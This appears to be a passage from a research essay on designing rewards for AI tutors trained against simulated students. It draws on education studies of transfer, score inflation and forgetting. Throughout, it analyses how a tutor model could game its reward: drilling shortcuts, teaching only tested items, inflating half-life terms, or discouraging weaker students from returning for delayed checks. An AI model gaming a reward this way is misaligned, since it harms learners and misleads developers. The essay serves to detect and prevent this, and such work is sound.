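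The researchers turned 90 puzzles from linguistics competitions into short lessons on the grammar, spelling or number words of little-known languages. Few people have written about these languages online, so a student model is unlikely to know the answers already. Ten language models each wrote a set of slides for every lesson. The student was Qwen3-VL-8B, a language model that can read images. It attempted the original questions before and after studying the slides, then answered two near-transfer and two far-transfer items. The near items required applying the taught rules to new words in the same pattern, and the far items required using those rules in another area of knowledge or for another purpose.

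Near-transfer accuracy ranged from 32 to 42 percent across the ten systems, and far-transfer accuracy from 11 to 16 percent. Wu and colleagues conclude that the slides support reusing local patterns better than generalisation. But they describe a pre-lesson test only for the original questions. Without a starting score on the transfer items, we can't separate the effect of the slides from the greater difficulty of the far-transfer items.

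Comparing how the systems rank on near and far items is more useful, because all of them were tested on the same items. The rank correlation between the published near and far scores is about −0.5, so systems with better near results tended to have slightly worse far results. Slides by Claude Opus 4.7 shared the best near score (41.7 percent) but led to only 12.2 percent on far items, while slides by Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-lowest near score (32.0 percent) and the highest far score (16.3 percent). The negative correlation may be chance, because there are only ten systems and, with about 180 far items per system, the gap between those two far scores is seven correct answers. Even so, the scores give no reason to substitute near items for far ones.

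The gap between near and far also depends on the material. It was largest, at 30.7 percentage points, for puzzles in which the student completes a table of word forms. These tables show a pattern very clearly, and the puzzles also had the largest average learning gains. The gap was 9.6 points in a mixed group of other puzzles, including number systems and word order.

In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues deliberately damaged good slides in several ways. When they leaked test answers, the score on the repeated questions rose by 0.5 points and the far-transfer score fell by 5.0, apparently on the ten-point scale they use elsewhere in the experiment. A far-transfer question can therefore help detect leaked solutions that raise scores on repeated questions.

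Thirty people also used slides from three of the systems. Their results ranked the systems in the same order as the simulated student's results did. In 85.7 percent of cases, the two also agreed on whether scores on an individual puzzle rose or fell. This is encouraging, but with only three systems, the rankings would match by chance one time in six.

Research on productive failure provides stronger evidence that procedural and conceptual results can differ in people. In this teaching method, developed by Manu Kapur, who also worked on EDUARDO, students first try to solve a problem they haven't learned to solve, and usually fail. The teacher then explains the standard method, starting from their attempts. *Productive Failure in Learning Math* (2014) compared this with explaining the method first and giving problems afterwards, for secondary-school students learning about standard deviation.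 Both groups calculated it about equally well, but the students who tried to solve the problem first did better on conceptual questions and transfer problems.

*When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* (Sinha and Kapur, 2021) combined 53 studies that compared giving students problems before instruction with giving them instruction first. Students who started with problems did better by an average of 0.36 standard deviations, but for children in grades two to five the results favoured instruction first.

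A reward based only on calculation problems would be about the same for both kinds of lesson. A transfer problem would earn the better lesson a higher reward, provided that the simulated student benefits from struggle as people do, which nobody has established.

### Practice can also build understanding

Developers have good reason to keep some near problems in the reward. In *Developing Conceptual Understanding and Procedural Skill in Mathematics* (2001), Rittle-Johnson, Siegler and Alibali studied children learning to place decimal fractions on a number line. Children who understood more at the start gained more skill from practice, and children who gained more skill improved more in understanding. The researchers describe an iterative process in which each kind of knowledge supports the other.

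On this view, practicing a routine can help a student understand the idea behind it. A student who lists 2,005, 2,007, 2,009 and 2,011 for several triangles may notice why the numbers go up in twos and where they have to stop. Taking that practice away would slow her understanding as well.

The objection is right about many procedures, but whether it applies depends on what the procedure makes the student think about. To place 0.4 on a line, she has to think about how large 0.4 is. To list the possible third sides of a triangle, she has to think about their limits. But she can subtract 1 from the shorter side many times without learning that any two sides together must be longer than the third. Practice in listing the sides should help with an odd perimeter more than practice in subtracting 1, so a test with a changed structure can be used to identify useful practice without anyone having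 to classify it in advance. Near problems can stay in the reward, as long as they aren't all of it.

### Three kinds of broader reward

The simplest broader reward is the student's average score on a quiz of several held-out problems from different parts of the domain. A second design uses scenarios, which are problems the student can solve only by getting several ideas right at once. A third replaces the test with a judge, usually a language model, that compares two whole sessions and chooses the one with the better teaching.

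The triangle problem needs two ideas, the limits on the third side and the link between an even perimeter and whether the sides are odd or even. Suppose a student applies the first correctly with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.2, independently. The tutor has time to raise one of these probabilities by 0.2.

| Lesson | Limits | Odd and even | Quiz (average) | Scenario (both needed) |
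|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| More work on limits | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| More work on odd and even | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

The quiz gives the tutor the same reward for either lesson. The scenario gives a larger reward for working on the weaker idea, because the student's chance of getting both right is the product of the two probabilities. With a quiz, the tutor will choose whichever idea is quicker to teach, even if the student already knows most of it. Suppose an equally long lesson on odd and even raised the student's probability of getting that idea right by only 0.05. On the quiz, the reward would be clearly higher for teaching limits, at 0.50 against 0.425. On the scenario, the two rewards would be almost equal, at 0.16 against 0.15.

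Scenarios that combine several ideas have two drawbacks. A student's chance of solving one is roughly the product of their chances on each idea, so weak students rarely succeed and the tutor gets little to learn from. A routine can also cover a whole combination of ideas. The triangle problem combines two, and a student can still solve it with one subtraction. A developer therefore has to vary which ideas go together, as well as the numbers.

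A judge can reward things that no test problem covers, such as a clear explanation that the student needed but wasn't asked about later. To turn its choices into a reward, developers usually fit a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each session a score s so that

chance that the judge prefers session A to session B = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If A scores 1 point more than B, the judge prefers A about 73 percent of the time. A second model learns to predict these scores from the sessions, and the tutor trains on its predictions. Showing the judge each pair in both orders is sensible because language models sometimes favour whichever option comes first.

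However, the judge can only rate how good the teaching looks. In the slide experiments, a panel of three language models rated each system's content and teaching design. Across the ten systems, the design rating had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the learning gain on the repeated questions, compared with 0.38 for content. Wu and colleagues warn that ten systems are too few for firm conclusions and that the judges tended to overrate slides that looked like lessons but lacked depth.

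The judges' ratings of the teaching were a fair guide to how much the student improved on questions it had already seen, but their correlation with far transfer, if one calculates it from the published scores, is about zero. This doesn't prove that judges miss transfer, because the far scores differ by only a few answers and so can't support a strong correlation. A developer who wants transfer should still test for it. Test problems are better used as the main reward, with a judge as a check on the conversation, as in EDUARDO's gates.

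Which of these rewards works best also depends on the simulated student. The tutor can concentrate on a few ideas if practicing one helps the student with others; otherwise, it must teach every idea separately to do well on a quiz. In a mathematical learner model, the developer sets how much learning one idea helps with others, so it makes sense to compare rewards on more than one kind of student before choosing.

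### Audit items in school tests

A test with a changed structure stops exposing a drilled routine once the change becomes regular, because a tutor can drill the changed version too. For an odd perimeter, the answer is always the length of the shorter side. If half of the test problems ask for an even perimeter and half for an odd one, a tutor can teach two rules instead of one: subtract 1 from that length for even, and leave it unchanged for odd.

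School testing has the same difficulty. Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, trace score inflation to predictable recurrences in how people write tests. They treat a test as a collection of performance elements, meaning everything that affects a student's score or that people want to infer from it. Each element has two weights. The test weight is how much the score changes when the student improves on that element alone:

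test weight of element i = ∂(score) / ∂(performance on i)

The inference weight is how much the element matters for what people want to learn from the test. It has no exact formula, because nobody specifies in full what a test should represent. Inflation becomes possible when the test weight and the inference weight differ. For example, subtracting 1 from a side length has a very high test weight on EDUARDO's variants of the triangle problem but an inference weight of almost zero.

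Small habits in choosing numbers can cause such mismatches. Koretz and Béguin mention a preparation book for the Massachusetts tenth-grade test that advises students to memorise a few common ratios, such as 3:4:5 and 5:12:13, because questions on Pythagoras' theorem usually have whole-number answers. A student who follows this advice can solve the right-angled triangle with sides of 6 and 8 without using the theorem. EDUARDO's variants have a similar regularity, because the model that wrote them had to choose numbers that give a clean answer. A triangle with sides of 6 and 7 and a hypotenuse of √85 would test the theorem better.

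Koretz and Béguin propose a self-monitoring assessment, which combines ordinary items with a smaller number of audit items that avoid the test's recurring patterns. Content audit items cover material that the ordinary items leave out. Style audit items cover the same material but present it differently. If students improve on the ordinary items but not on the audit items, the gains may be inflated. Koretz and Béguin cite research on an American graduate admission test in which people found close variants of a mathematics question easier than questions with the same mathematical content in another style.

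In school testing, it is hard to decide when to introduce audit items. Including them from the first year gives everyone a fair starting point, but the test writers don't yet know which patterns in the test teachers will exploit, and teachers can study the audit items along with the rest. If the writers wait a few years, they can read the preparation books and target the shortcuts people use. Without the starting point, though, they can't tell whether students find the new items hard because earlier gains were inflated or because the items are harder. Koretz and Béguin also suggest rotating several sets of audit items, so that each is absent for a few years, or combining items introduced early with items introduced later.

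Researchers can still compare schools without a baseline. An earlier study of Kentucky's state test by Koretz and Barron, described in the same article, compared the difficulty of new and reused questions across schools. In three of four mathematics comparisons, the new questions were somewhat harder, relative to the reused ones, in schools whose scores had risen quickly. The study found no such relationship in reading. It probably understated the difference, because new questions that resemble old ones make a weak audit.

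*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (2016) describes the first trials of self-monitoring assessments, which used New York mathematics tests in three grades. Earlier research had found score inflation in New York, and the audit items detected it in many of the trials. The difference in performance between ordinary and audit items was related to school poverty and to whether students had scored just below the "Proficient" mark the year before. The relationship with prior scores makes sense because lifting those students over the mark is the quickest way to improve a school's results.

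The trials also produced several null findings, but their design probably understated score inflation. An audit item exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on it, and item writers can't always guess which shortcut teachers have used. A small difference in scores between the two kinds of item is therefore only weak evidence against inflation.

### Fresh tests and payment by rank

Koretz and Béguin think it impractical to make the whole test unpredictable, because that would take too many new questions and make it hard to compare one year with the next. States normally repeat some questions to put different years on a common scale. If teachers have prepared students for the repeated questions, score inflation distorts the scale itself.

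*Pay for Percentile* (Barlevy and Neal, 2012) proposes a way to reward teachers without putting tests from different years on a common scale. The scheme compares each student only with students elsewhere who started from a similar score. For example, if 20 students in different schools had the same result last year and one of them now does better than 15 of the other 19, her teacher gets credit for winning 15 of 19 comparisons. The teacher's bonus depends on the average over the whole class. Only the order of the students counts, and a harder test can lower everyone's score without changing that order. The authorities can therefore write a completely new test each year, in any format, which leaves teachers with little to gain from studying old tests.

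GRPO already trains a tutor in much the same way, by comparing rewards within a group. If a harder test lowers all eight rewards in a group by 0.2, the update is unchanged. A developer can therefore test one group with an odd-perimeter problem, ask for an explanation in the next, and use a problem in a new context in the one after that, without working out how success on one test compares with success on another. Making that comparison is the main technical obstacle in schools, but it is hardly an obstacle here. A language model can write the extra problems.

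All the dialogues in a group should get the same test, however. If each gets its own, a tutor can score higher because its student drew an easier problem. With eight attempts per dialogue, chance alone moves the solve rate by about 0.18. If the difficulty of the test problems also varies by 0.20, the combined variation is √(0.18² + 0.20²), or about 0.27. The tutor also must not be able to tell from the tutored problem or its instructions what kind of test will follow.

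If all eight dialogues consist of drill, ranking them still rewards the best drill. Ranks also don't show whether students overall are learning more than last year. Barlevy and Neal propose tracking that with a separate test that doesn't affect pay. The same division suits a tutor, with varied problems used for the reward and a separate audit set used to check whether the gains are real.

### Auditing a trained tutor

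Before training starts, the developer divides the test problems by type rather than at random. If the reward uses new numbers, odd perimeters and some mixed problems, the audit set might use explanations, new contexts and a few structural changes that appear nowhere in the reward. A random division would put the same types in both sets, so a tutor that had learned to drill all of them would pass the audit, as the students in the 1991 district did on the parallel form.

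The tutor then trains on the rewarded problems. At intervals, the developer measures both gains but never uses the audit results to update the tutor. The figures below are invented.

| Stage of training | Gain on rewarded problems | Gain on audit problems | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Halfway | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| End | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

In the first half, both gains rise. The audit gain rises less, but this could be because far problems are harder, so the wider gap isn't alarming yet. In the second half, the rewarded gain rises by another 0.07 and the audit gain does not change. The tutor has probably moved from teaching to drill, or to something else that works only on the rewarded types. The developer can read dialogues from both stages to find out what changed, and go back to the halfway version if necessary.

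With about 500 problems, EDUARDO's gains had a margin of error of roughly ±0.04. An audit set of 50 would have a margin about three times as large, which could hide every difference in this example. Using the same audit problems at each stage makes comparisons more precise, because differences in difficulty between problems cancel out.

Writing audit items late is much less of a problem for developers than for schools. Schools can't go back and test the students of 1986, but a developer can save every version of the tutor and the simulated student. If someone discovers the subtraction rule in the middle of training, the developer can write audit problems that it doesn't solve that day and also run them on the untrained tutor, which gives the baseline that schools lose by waiting. As in the Kentucky comparison, the developer can also look separately at problems with and without a known shortcut.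 If rewarded gains are large and audit gains small only where a shortcut exists, harder audit items can't be the whole explanation.

An audit set becomes less reliable as developers use it to choose between tutors, even if it never enters the reward. Suppose a developer trains ten equally good tutors and keeps the one with the best audit result. If chance moves each result by about 0.02, the best result will be about 0.03 too high on average. The choice may also favor habits that suit these particular problems. After many rounds of selection, the audit set has become a target in Goodhart's sense. Once the set has guided a decision, the developer should therefore move its problems into the reward or retire them, and take the final figures from a set that nobody has used before.

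An audit also needs someone who wants to know the result. Koretz and Béguin point out that when everyone in a system benefits from rising scores, an audit can only leave the gains as they are or make them look smaller. They conclude that getting one done takes a change of policy or an independent body with no stake in the scores. A company that advertises its tutor's learning gains is in a similar position, so an outside group could hold the final audit set.

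### When far problems are too hard

The simulated student in the slide experiments solved roughly one far item in eight. That average is usable for training, but it includes items that the student almost never solves. If the student solves a problem in 2 percent of attempts whatever the tutor does, then with eight dialogues per group and eight attempts per dialogue, all 64 attempts fail in about 27 percent of groups (0.98⁶⁴). The tutor learns nothing from those groups.

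Groups with a single success are worse. One dialogue has a reward of 1/8 and the other seven have 0. After GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, the lucky dialogue gets a score of about +2.6 and the others get about −0.4. When half the dialogues in a group do well and half do badly, the scores are only +1 and −1. So one lucky answer strengthens everything the tutor wrote in that dialogue more than a consistent success would. Developers can skip the division by the standard deviation or ignore groups with very few successes.

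EDUARDO avoids part of this difficulty by dropping pairs in which the student never solved one of the two problems. This is reasonable for near transfer, but with far problems it would remove many that a routine can't solve. The test problem needs to be one that the student can solve after good teaching. A developer can check this by giving the student an excellent explanation, written by a person or a much stronger model, and measuring the solve rate again. If the student still can't solve the problem, it is useless for the reward, even if solving it would take an understanding of the idea rather than a routine.

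Hard items also lower the coverage threshold, which was 60 percent in the drill model. Suppose that the gains per turn on near items stay the same (0.10 from drill, 0.06 from general teaching), but general teaching adds just 0.02 on far items. If w is the share of near items in the reward, drill earns more when

0.10 × w > 0.06 × w + 0.02 × (1 − w), or w > 1/3

General teaching would earn the tutor a higher reward than drilling only if more than two-thirds of the test items were far items. If general teaching doesn't improve results on far items, drilling earns more whenever the test includes any near items. Adding impossible problems therefore makes a test look demanding but gives the tutor no reason to stop drilling.

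Problems with a changed structure, the middle level of difficulty, can therefore make up much of the reward from the start, because the student can often solve them but a simple rule can't. The developer can add problems in new contexts as the solve rate rises. Starting with near problems alone is easier, but the tutor may have stopped explaining altogether by the time the developer adds harder ones, and training can't strengthen explanations that the tutor no longer gives.

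## Rewarding what the student still knows later

Every test problem discussed so far comes right after the dialogue. A student may solve the odd-perimeter triangle right away but not know how to start it a week later. A developer could base the reward on a delayed retention check, a test the student takes without help days or weeks after the lesson. This can change which lessons earn the highest reward, because the material students seemed to learn best is sometimes what they forget fastest.

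### Performance and learning

*Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines learning as relatively permanent changes in behaviour or knowledge that support long-term retention and transfer, and performance as what a teacher can observe and measure during a lesson or immediately after it. By these definitions, a test given right after the dialogue measures performance, even if the problem is new to the student.

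Soderstrom and Bjork review many studies in which learning changed without performance, or performance without learning. In a 1930 experiment, Tolman and Honzik put rats in a maze every day for 17 days. One group always found food at the end, a second never did, and a third found food only from day 11. Until then, the third group made as many errors as the rats that never found food. Its errors then dropped at once to about the level of the rats that always had, so it must have been learning the maze before there was any food.

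Learning can also continue after performance has reached its maximum. In a 1929 study by Krueger, people studied lists of words until they could recall every one. Some stopped there, and others studied the lists for twice as many rounds in total. The extra rounds couldn't improve a perfect score, but those who did them recalled more words in tests up to 28 days later. Similarly, once a simulated student solves the test problem in 16 of 16 attempts, the tutor can't raise its reward by strengthening the student's knowledge further.

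Doug Rohrer, a psychologist at the University of South Florida, and his collaborators found that a study session should last long enough for students to master the material, but that continuing to study the same material right afterward is inefficient.

Rewarding a tutor for immediate performance is especially problematic when performance and learning move in opposite directions. Bjork (1999) warns that some training conditions produce rapid improvement but poor retention or transfer, while others slow people down but help them later, so learners can mistake rapid progress for lasting learning. A program that trains a tutor using only immediate test results cannot correct for this.

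### Rereading and self-testing

Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, found such a reversal by changing only the delay before the final test. In their first experiment, 120 university students read two short passages, one about the sun and one about sea otters. They reread one passage and, for the other, wrote down everything they could remember, without feedback. The final test came 5 minutes, 2 days or 1 week later, and the researchers counted how many of a passage's 30 ideas each student recalled.

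In the second experiment, 180 students each worked on one passage over four periods. Some read it in all four periods, some read it in the first three and recalled it in the last, and some read it in the first and recalled it in the other three.

| Practice | Recalled after 5 minutes (percent) | After 2 days | After 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: read twice | 81 | 54 | 42 |
| Experiment 1: read once, recalled once | 75 | 68 | 56 |
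| Experiment 2: read in four periods | 83 | not tested | 40 |
| Experiment 2: read in three, recalled once | 78 | not tested | 56 |
| Experiment 2: read in one, recalled three times | 71 | not tested | 61 |

After 5 minutes, students who had read more did better in both experiments. After a week, the order was reversed, although the difference between 56 and 61 percent in the second experiment could be due to chance. Students who read in all four periods read the passage about 14 times, while those who recalled it three times read it only 3.4 times.

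In the second experiment, each recall period lasted 10 minutes and each reading period lasted 5, so students who recalled the passage three times worked for 35 minutes, while those who only read it worked for 20. The extra time could account for part of the difference after a week. It can't explain the result of the first experiment, where rereading and recall both took 7 minutes.

Asking the students how well they had learned would not have helped. At the end of the second experiment's practice session, those who had only read the passage rated their chances of remembering it in a week at 4.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who had recalled it three times rated theirs at 4.0.

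If one tutor had used rereading and another had used recall, a reward based on the 5-minute test would have strengthened rereading, and one based on either later test would have strengthened recall. However, the undergraduates were remembering facts from a text, and a student who has to solve problems needs more than facts.

### Blocked and mixed practice

*The shuffling of mathematics problems improves learning* (Rohrer and Taylor, 2007) is a study of mathematics practice. In most textbooks, nearly all the problems in a practice set are about the lesson the student has just had. A few books mix in problems from earlier lessons, which spreads practice on each topic over a longer period and puts different kinds of problems side by side.

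Rohrer and Taylor tested each change in a separate experiment with college students. In the first, students practised one kind of problem, and those who spaced out their practice did much better on a test a week later. In the second, students learned to solve several kinds of problem, then practised them either in blocks of one kind or in random order. They report that the mixed-practice group did far better a week later. Glessmer (2015) points out in a summary for teachers that the blocked-practice group had done substantially better during practice.

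The second experiment shows less about forgetting than Roediger and Karpicke's work does. In a mixed set, students have to decide which method each problem needs, whereas in a block they know the strategy before they read the problem (Rohrer, Dedrick and Stershic, 2014, *Interleaved Practice Improves Mathematics Learning*). The later test covered all the topics, so students from the blocked group had to make a choice they had hardly practised. They might have done badly on the same test an hour after practice. According to Rohrer (2009), in *The Effects of Spacing and Mixing Practice Problems*, spacing improves retention, while mixing helps students match a problem to the right idea or procedure.

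A dialogue about one problem followed immediately by one test problem is about as blocked as practice can be. The student never has to decide which method applies, and the tutor gets no reward for helping with that decision.

Mixed practice also works in ordinary classrooms. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Interleaved Mathematics Practice*, Rohrer, Dedrick and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 54 seventh-grade classes, with 787 students in one American school district, to mostly blocked or more mixed assignments. They published their plan in advance. According to the project record from IES, a US government agency, students with more mixed practice scored 61 percent on an unannounced test, compared with 38 percent for the others. The difference of 0.83 standard deviations is very large for a change in the order of homework problems.

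What Works Clearinghouse's *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Interleaved Mathematics Practice* (2020), an official review of the trial, gave the design its highest rating. But the trial can't show which feature of mixed practice produced the effect. As Matuschak notes in his summary, mixing problems also spaces them out and makes students recall methods from earlier lessons. This hardly matters to a teacher choosing homework, but a developer who wants to build the effect into a simulated student would need to know which feature is responsible.

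### How a forgetting curve changes the reward

A forgetting curve gives the chance that a student can still do something after a certain time. A common version uses a half-life, the time in which the chance falls by half:

chance after t days = starting chance × 2^(−t / half-life)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that drill gives a student a 0.9 chance of solving a problem immediately afterward, and that this chance halves every 2 days. Effortful practice, in which the student works out the method and then recalls it without help, gives only a 0.7 chance, but that chance halves every 14 days.

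| Time after the lesson | Drill | Effortful practice |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 1 day | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 2 days | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| 7 days | 0.08 | 0.49 |
| 14 days | 0.01 | 0.35 |

The two curves cross after about 20 hours, so with the same student and the same lessons, an immediate test favours drill and a test the next day or later favours effortful practice.

A delay doesn't always have this effect. If the half-life for drill were 10 days instead of 2, the curves would cross after almost 13 days. A check after one week would find 0.55 for drill and 0.49 for effortful practice, so it would still reward drill. To choose a useful delay, a developer needs to know roughly how quickly students forget each kind of lesson.

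Real forgetting also doesn't follow the formula exactly. In Roediger and Karpicke's first experiment, recall after rereading fell from 81 to 42 percent in a week, a half-life of about 7 days. With that half-life, the formula predicts about 67 percent after 2 days, but the students recalled only 54 percent. They forgot quickly at first and more slowly afterwards. For the passage they had recalled once, the formula predicts 69 percent after 2 days, close to the actual 68.

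### Why a frozen language model does not forget

The student in TutorRL and EDUARDO is a language model whose weights stay fixed. Even if a year passed between the dialogue and the test, the student would read the same transcript and choose its words with the same probabilities.

Hiding the tutor's words, as EDUARDO does, differs from forgetting. People forget some of what they said and remember some of what they heard, whereas a rule the simulated student copied down once stays in its notes word for word.

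A developer could try to imitate forgetting by deleting some of the student's messages at random. Suppose each message has a 0.3 chance of surviving until the test. A rule the student writes in one message survives with probability 0.3, and a rule it writes in five messages survives in at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. The tutor would earn more reward by making the student repeat the rule five times in a row, which is close to the immediate repetition that Rohrer and his collaborators found inefficient for people.

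Another option is to tell the simulated student that a week has passed and ask it to answer accordingly. Its answers would depend on what the model predicts people forget. Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues found that simulated students rarely make the errors real students make, even within a lesson. Anyone who wanted to use performance after an imaginary week as a reward would first need to check it against real students.

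### Learner models that forget

A developer can replace the language-model student with a mathematical learner model that tracks how well the student remembers each item. Zhai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Learning in Online Education*, did this for English vocabulary. They had about 23 million learning records from 33,700 users of MaiMemo, a large Asian language-learning app. Their tutor only chooses which word the student should study or review next, and doesn't talk with the student.

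The learner model, a neural network trained on these records, predicts three things: how likely the learner is to recall a word, how long the word's half-life will be after another review, and how likely the learner is to keep using the app. The reward for each interaction is

reward = (1 − p) + β × (new half-life − old half-life)

Here p is the chance that the learner could recall the word just before studying it. The first term is the immediate gain, because the model assumes the learner knows the word perfectly right after studying it. The second term is the gain in retention, weighted by β. If a word has a half-life of 4 days and the learner last saw it 4 days ago, p is 0.5 and the immediate gain is 0.5. If the review extends the half-life to 7 days, the second term adds 3 × β.

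Zhai and colleagues tested the tutor on 1,000 simulated learners, who had 28 days to learn 1,000 words with 150 interactions a day. A simulated exam at the end covered all the words. The learners scored 55.9 percent on average, compared with 22.4 percent under the best earlier scheduling system tested. The average included learners who had dropped out.

Part of this advantage probably comes from keeping learners in the course. The tutor's training gives less weight to future rewards when the learner is likely to quit. With this tutor, 31.1 percent of learners completed the course, compared with 11.2 percent under the earlier system. Removing this weighting reduced performance more than any other change the researchers tried.

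To see what the retention term adds, Zhai and colleagues also trained a version of the tutor without it. They published the detailed results for one simulated learner:

| Result for one simulated learner | With the retention term | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Words introduced by day 7 | 288 | 326 |
| Words introduced by the end | 781 | 691 |
| Final exam score | 63.2 | 51.8 |

Without the retention term, the tutor introduced words faster but then had to spend much of the second half of the course on words the learner had forgotten. With it, the tutor reviewed more from the start and eventually covered more words. As in the human experiments, the slower start led to the better final result. Exam scores for the whole simulated group were also lower without the term.

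The exam results came from a learner model, not from people. This model was built from different users' records than the one used in training, which guards against a tutor that exploits quirks of one data set. But both models have the same design, so they share its assumptions, including a type of forgetting curve that fitted Roediger and Karpicke's rereading results poorly.

Another weakness of MaiMemo's records is that they describe what learners believe they remember. The app shows a word and asks learners whether they know it, are uncertain or have forgotten it. In Roediger and Karpicke's study, the most confident students remembered least after a week, so a tutor trained on these self-reports could come to favour reviews that make words feel familiar.

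A tutor could also exploit this formula, because it rewards each extra day of half-life whether or not the student will notice the difference. Suppose one review extends a half-life from 100 to 120 days and another extends one from 10 to 20 days. The first earns twice the retention reward, but after 28 days it has raised the chance of recall only from 0.82 to 0.85, while the second has raised it from 0.14 to 0.38. The tutor could therefore earn a high reward by reviewing words the student already knows very well. Rewarding the predicted chance of recall on a particular date would remove this incentive, though the tutor would then concentrate on that date.

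A similar learner model for mathematics would have to represent how each idea was taught. In the vocabulary model, a learner knows a word perfectly after any interaction, so a poor explanation works as well as a good one. If the mathematics model extended the half-life equally after every review, the tutor would choose whatever review took the fewest turns, which would often be drill. The model would have to extend the half-life more after recall without help than after rereading, by an amount estimated from real students.

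### Early signs of later retention

A developer could look for a measure, taken soon after the lesson, that predicts later retention, instead of modelling forgetting in full. This assumes the prediction stays accurate once the tutor has learned to improve the early measure, which Goodhart's law gives a reason to doubt.

Roediger and Karpicke's results suggest which measures might work. Their students solved multiplication problems for 5 minutes between practice and the earliest test, and rereading still beat recall, so a short distraction isn't enough to reveal the benefit of recall. A test after 2 days would have been enough, because recall beat rereading by 14 percentage points both then and after a week. For material like this, a two-day check could replace a one-week check and save five days of waiting.

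Unaided recall during the lesson was another good sign, since students who recalled the passage more often remembered more of it a week later. Rewarding such recall might bring back the independent work that disappeared from EDUARDO's tutor. But the tutor could easily exploit this reward by stating a rule, asking the student to recall it in the next message, and counting that as successful recall. In Roediger and Karpicke's experiments, students had to reconstruct a whole passage from its title after a break, which is much harder than repeating a rule they had just been told.

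Developers can also train a model to predict retention from everything that happened in a lesson. The half-life in the vocabulary tutor is one such prediction. Zhai and colleagues trained the model behind it on whether learners said they could recall a word the next time they saw it. They used records from a period when the app chose words at random, which helps because the data include many different sequences of study. A trained tutor may still settle on sequences that almost never occur at random, where the prediction is least reliable. The developer would need to test real students on those sequences from time to time and correct the model.

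### Delayed checks with people

Testing real students after a delay avoids these assumptions about memory, but it is slow. If an EDUARDO run needed 100 sequential updates and each had to wait a week for test results, the run would take almost two years instead of about half a day.

It would also require the developer to recruit 32,000 students, if each of the run's 25,600 dialogues needed a different person and 80 percent of them came back for the test. The results would be noisier, because a person can meet a problem for the first time only once and normally gives one answer, while a simulated student can start the same lesson afresh many times and attempt the test repeatedly after each.

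Delayed checks are therefore more practical for comparing finished tutors. Suppose that 50 percent of students can solve a problem a week after working with one tutor and 60 percent after working with another. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference with one question per student, the developer needs results from nearly 400 students for each tutor, which means recruiting almost 500 if a fifth don't return. Asking each student several questions would reduce the number of students needed. A popular learning app could run such a comparison in a few weeks. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a delayed check in *CANINE* to evaluate an automated coach that teaches people to walk with a robot guide dog, and report that the improvement in skill lasted two weeks.

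A tutor trained on real delayed checks could still find shortcuts, most obviously by reviewing only the items the check will cover. Suppose a student has learned 20 words, each with a half-life of 2 days, and each review doubles a word's half-life. The tutor has time for 20 reviews, and a check 7 days later will cover 5 of the words.

| Use of the 20 reviews | Recall of the 5 tested words | Recall of all 20 words |
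|---|---|---|
| One review of each word | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Four reviews of each tested word | 0.86 | 0.28 |

The tutor almost triples its reward by concentrating on the tested words, but the student ends up knowing slightly less of the whole list. This is the item-teaching that Popham described, spread over a longer period. The developer can prevent it by drawing the test items at random from the whole list only after the tutor has finished its reviews.

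A tutor's average reward can also rise when weaker students don't return for the delayed check. Suppose half of 100 students have a 0.7 chance of passing and the other half have a 0.3 chance, for an average of 0.50. If the tutor discourages 30 of the weaker students and they don't come back, the average among the remaining 70 is 0.59, although nobody has learned more. The vocabulary exam avoids this by including learners who dropped out. With real students, a developer can count a missing result as a failure, but then the tutor also earns reward for persuading students to come back, whether or not they remember anything.

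A tutor can also learn to teach to a fixed test date. Rohrer and his collaborators found that the benefit of spacing depends on both the gap between study sessions and the time until the test. A tutor whose students are always tested after 7 days would learn the gaps that suit 7 days, but students who need the material for an exam in three months might do better with longer ones. If the date varies and is hidden from the tutor, the tutor gains less by preparing students for any particular day.

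Finally, a check affects what the student remembers, because recalling something strengthens the memory of it, as Roediger and Karpicke showed. Students who take a test after 2 days will probably do better after a week than students who don't, so the later result is hard to credit to the tutor. A developer who wants results for both dates can test different students on each date or use different items.

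### Crossing delay with transfer

A delayed check on the tutored problem can still reward rote learning. Pan and Bjork (2020) distinguish the aim of retention, which means keeping knowledge over weeks, months and years, from the aim of transfer, which means applying it in situations that differ from the lesson. A student can achieve one without the other.

The table below illustrates this with the triangle problem from the earlier sections. Each student either learned the rule of subtracting 1 from the shorter side or understood why the third side has limits. Each then either had no further practice or practiced recalling the material without help over several days. The results are simplified so that each student remembers either everything or nothing.

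| What the student learned | Same problem, now | Odd perimeter, now | Same problem, after a week | Odd perimeter, after a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule, no later practice | solves it | fails | fails | fails |
| The rule, with later practice | solves it | fails | solves it | fails |
| The idea, no later practice | solves it | solves it | fails | fails |
| The idea, with later practice | solves it | solves it | solves it | solves it |

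Only the test in the last column separates the fourth student from the other three. A delayed test on the same problem can't distinguish the second student from the fourth, and an immediate test on a different problem can't distinguish the third from the fourth.

A delay can even favour drill, because a short rule may be easier to remember than an argument. Suppose both kinds of lesson give a student a 0.9 chance of solving the tutored problem immediately, but that chance halves every 30 days for the rule and every 14 days for the argument. An immediate test rewards both lessons equally. After a week, the chance is 0.77 with the rule and 0.64 with the argument, so a delayed test rewards the rule more. On an odd-perimeter problem, the rule would get no reward at either time.

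A delayed test of the same word is a reasonable measure of vocabulary learning, because knowing what a word means is mostly remembering it. Repeating the same problem is a weaker test in mathematics, since a student may remember last week's answer and still know very little.

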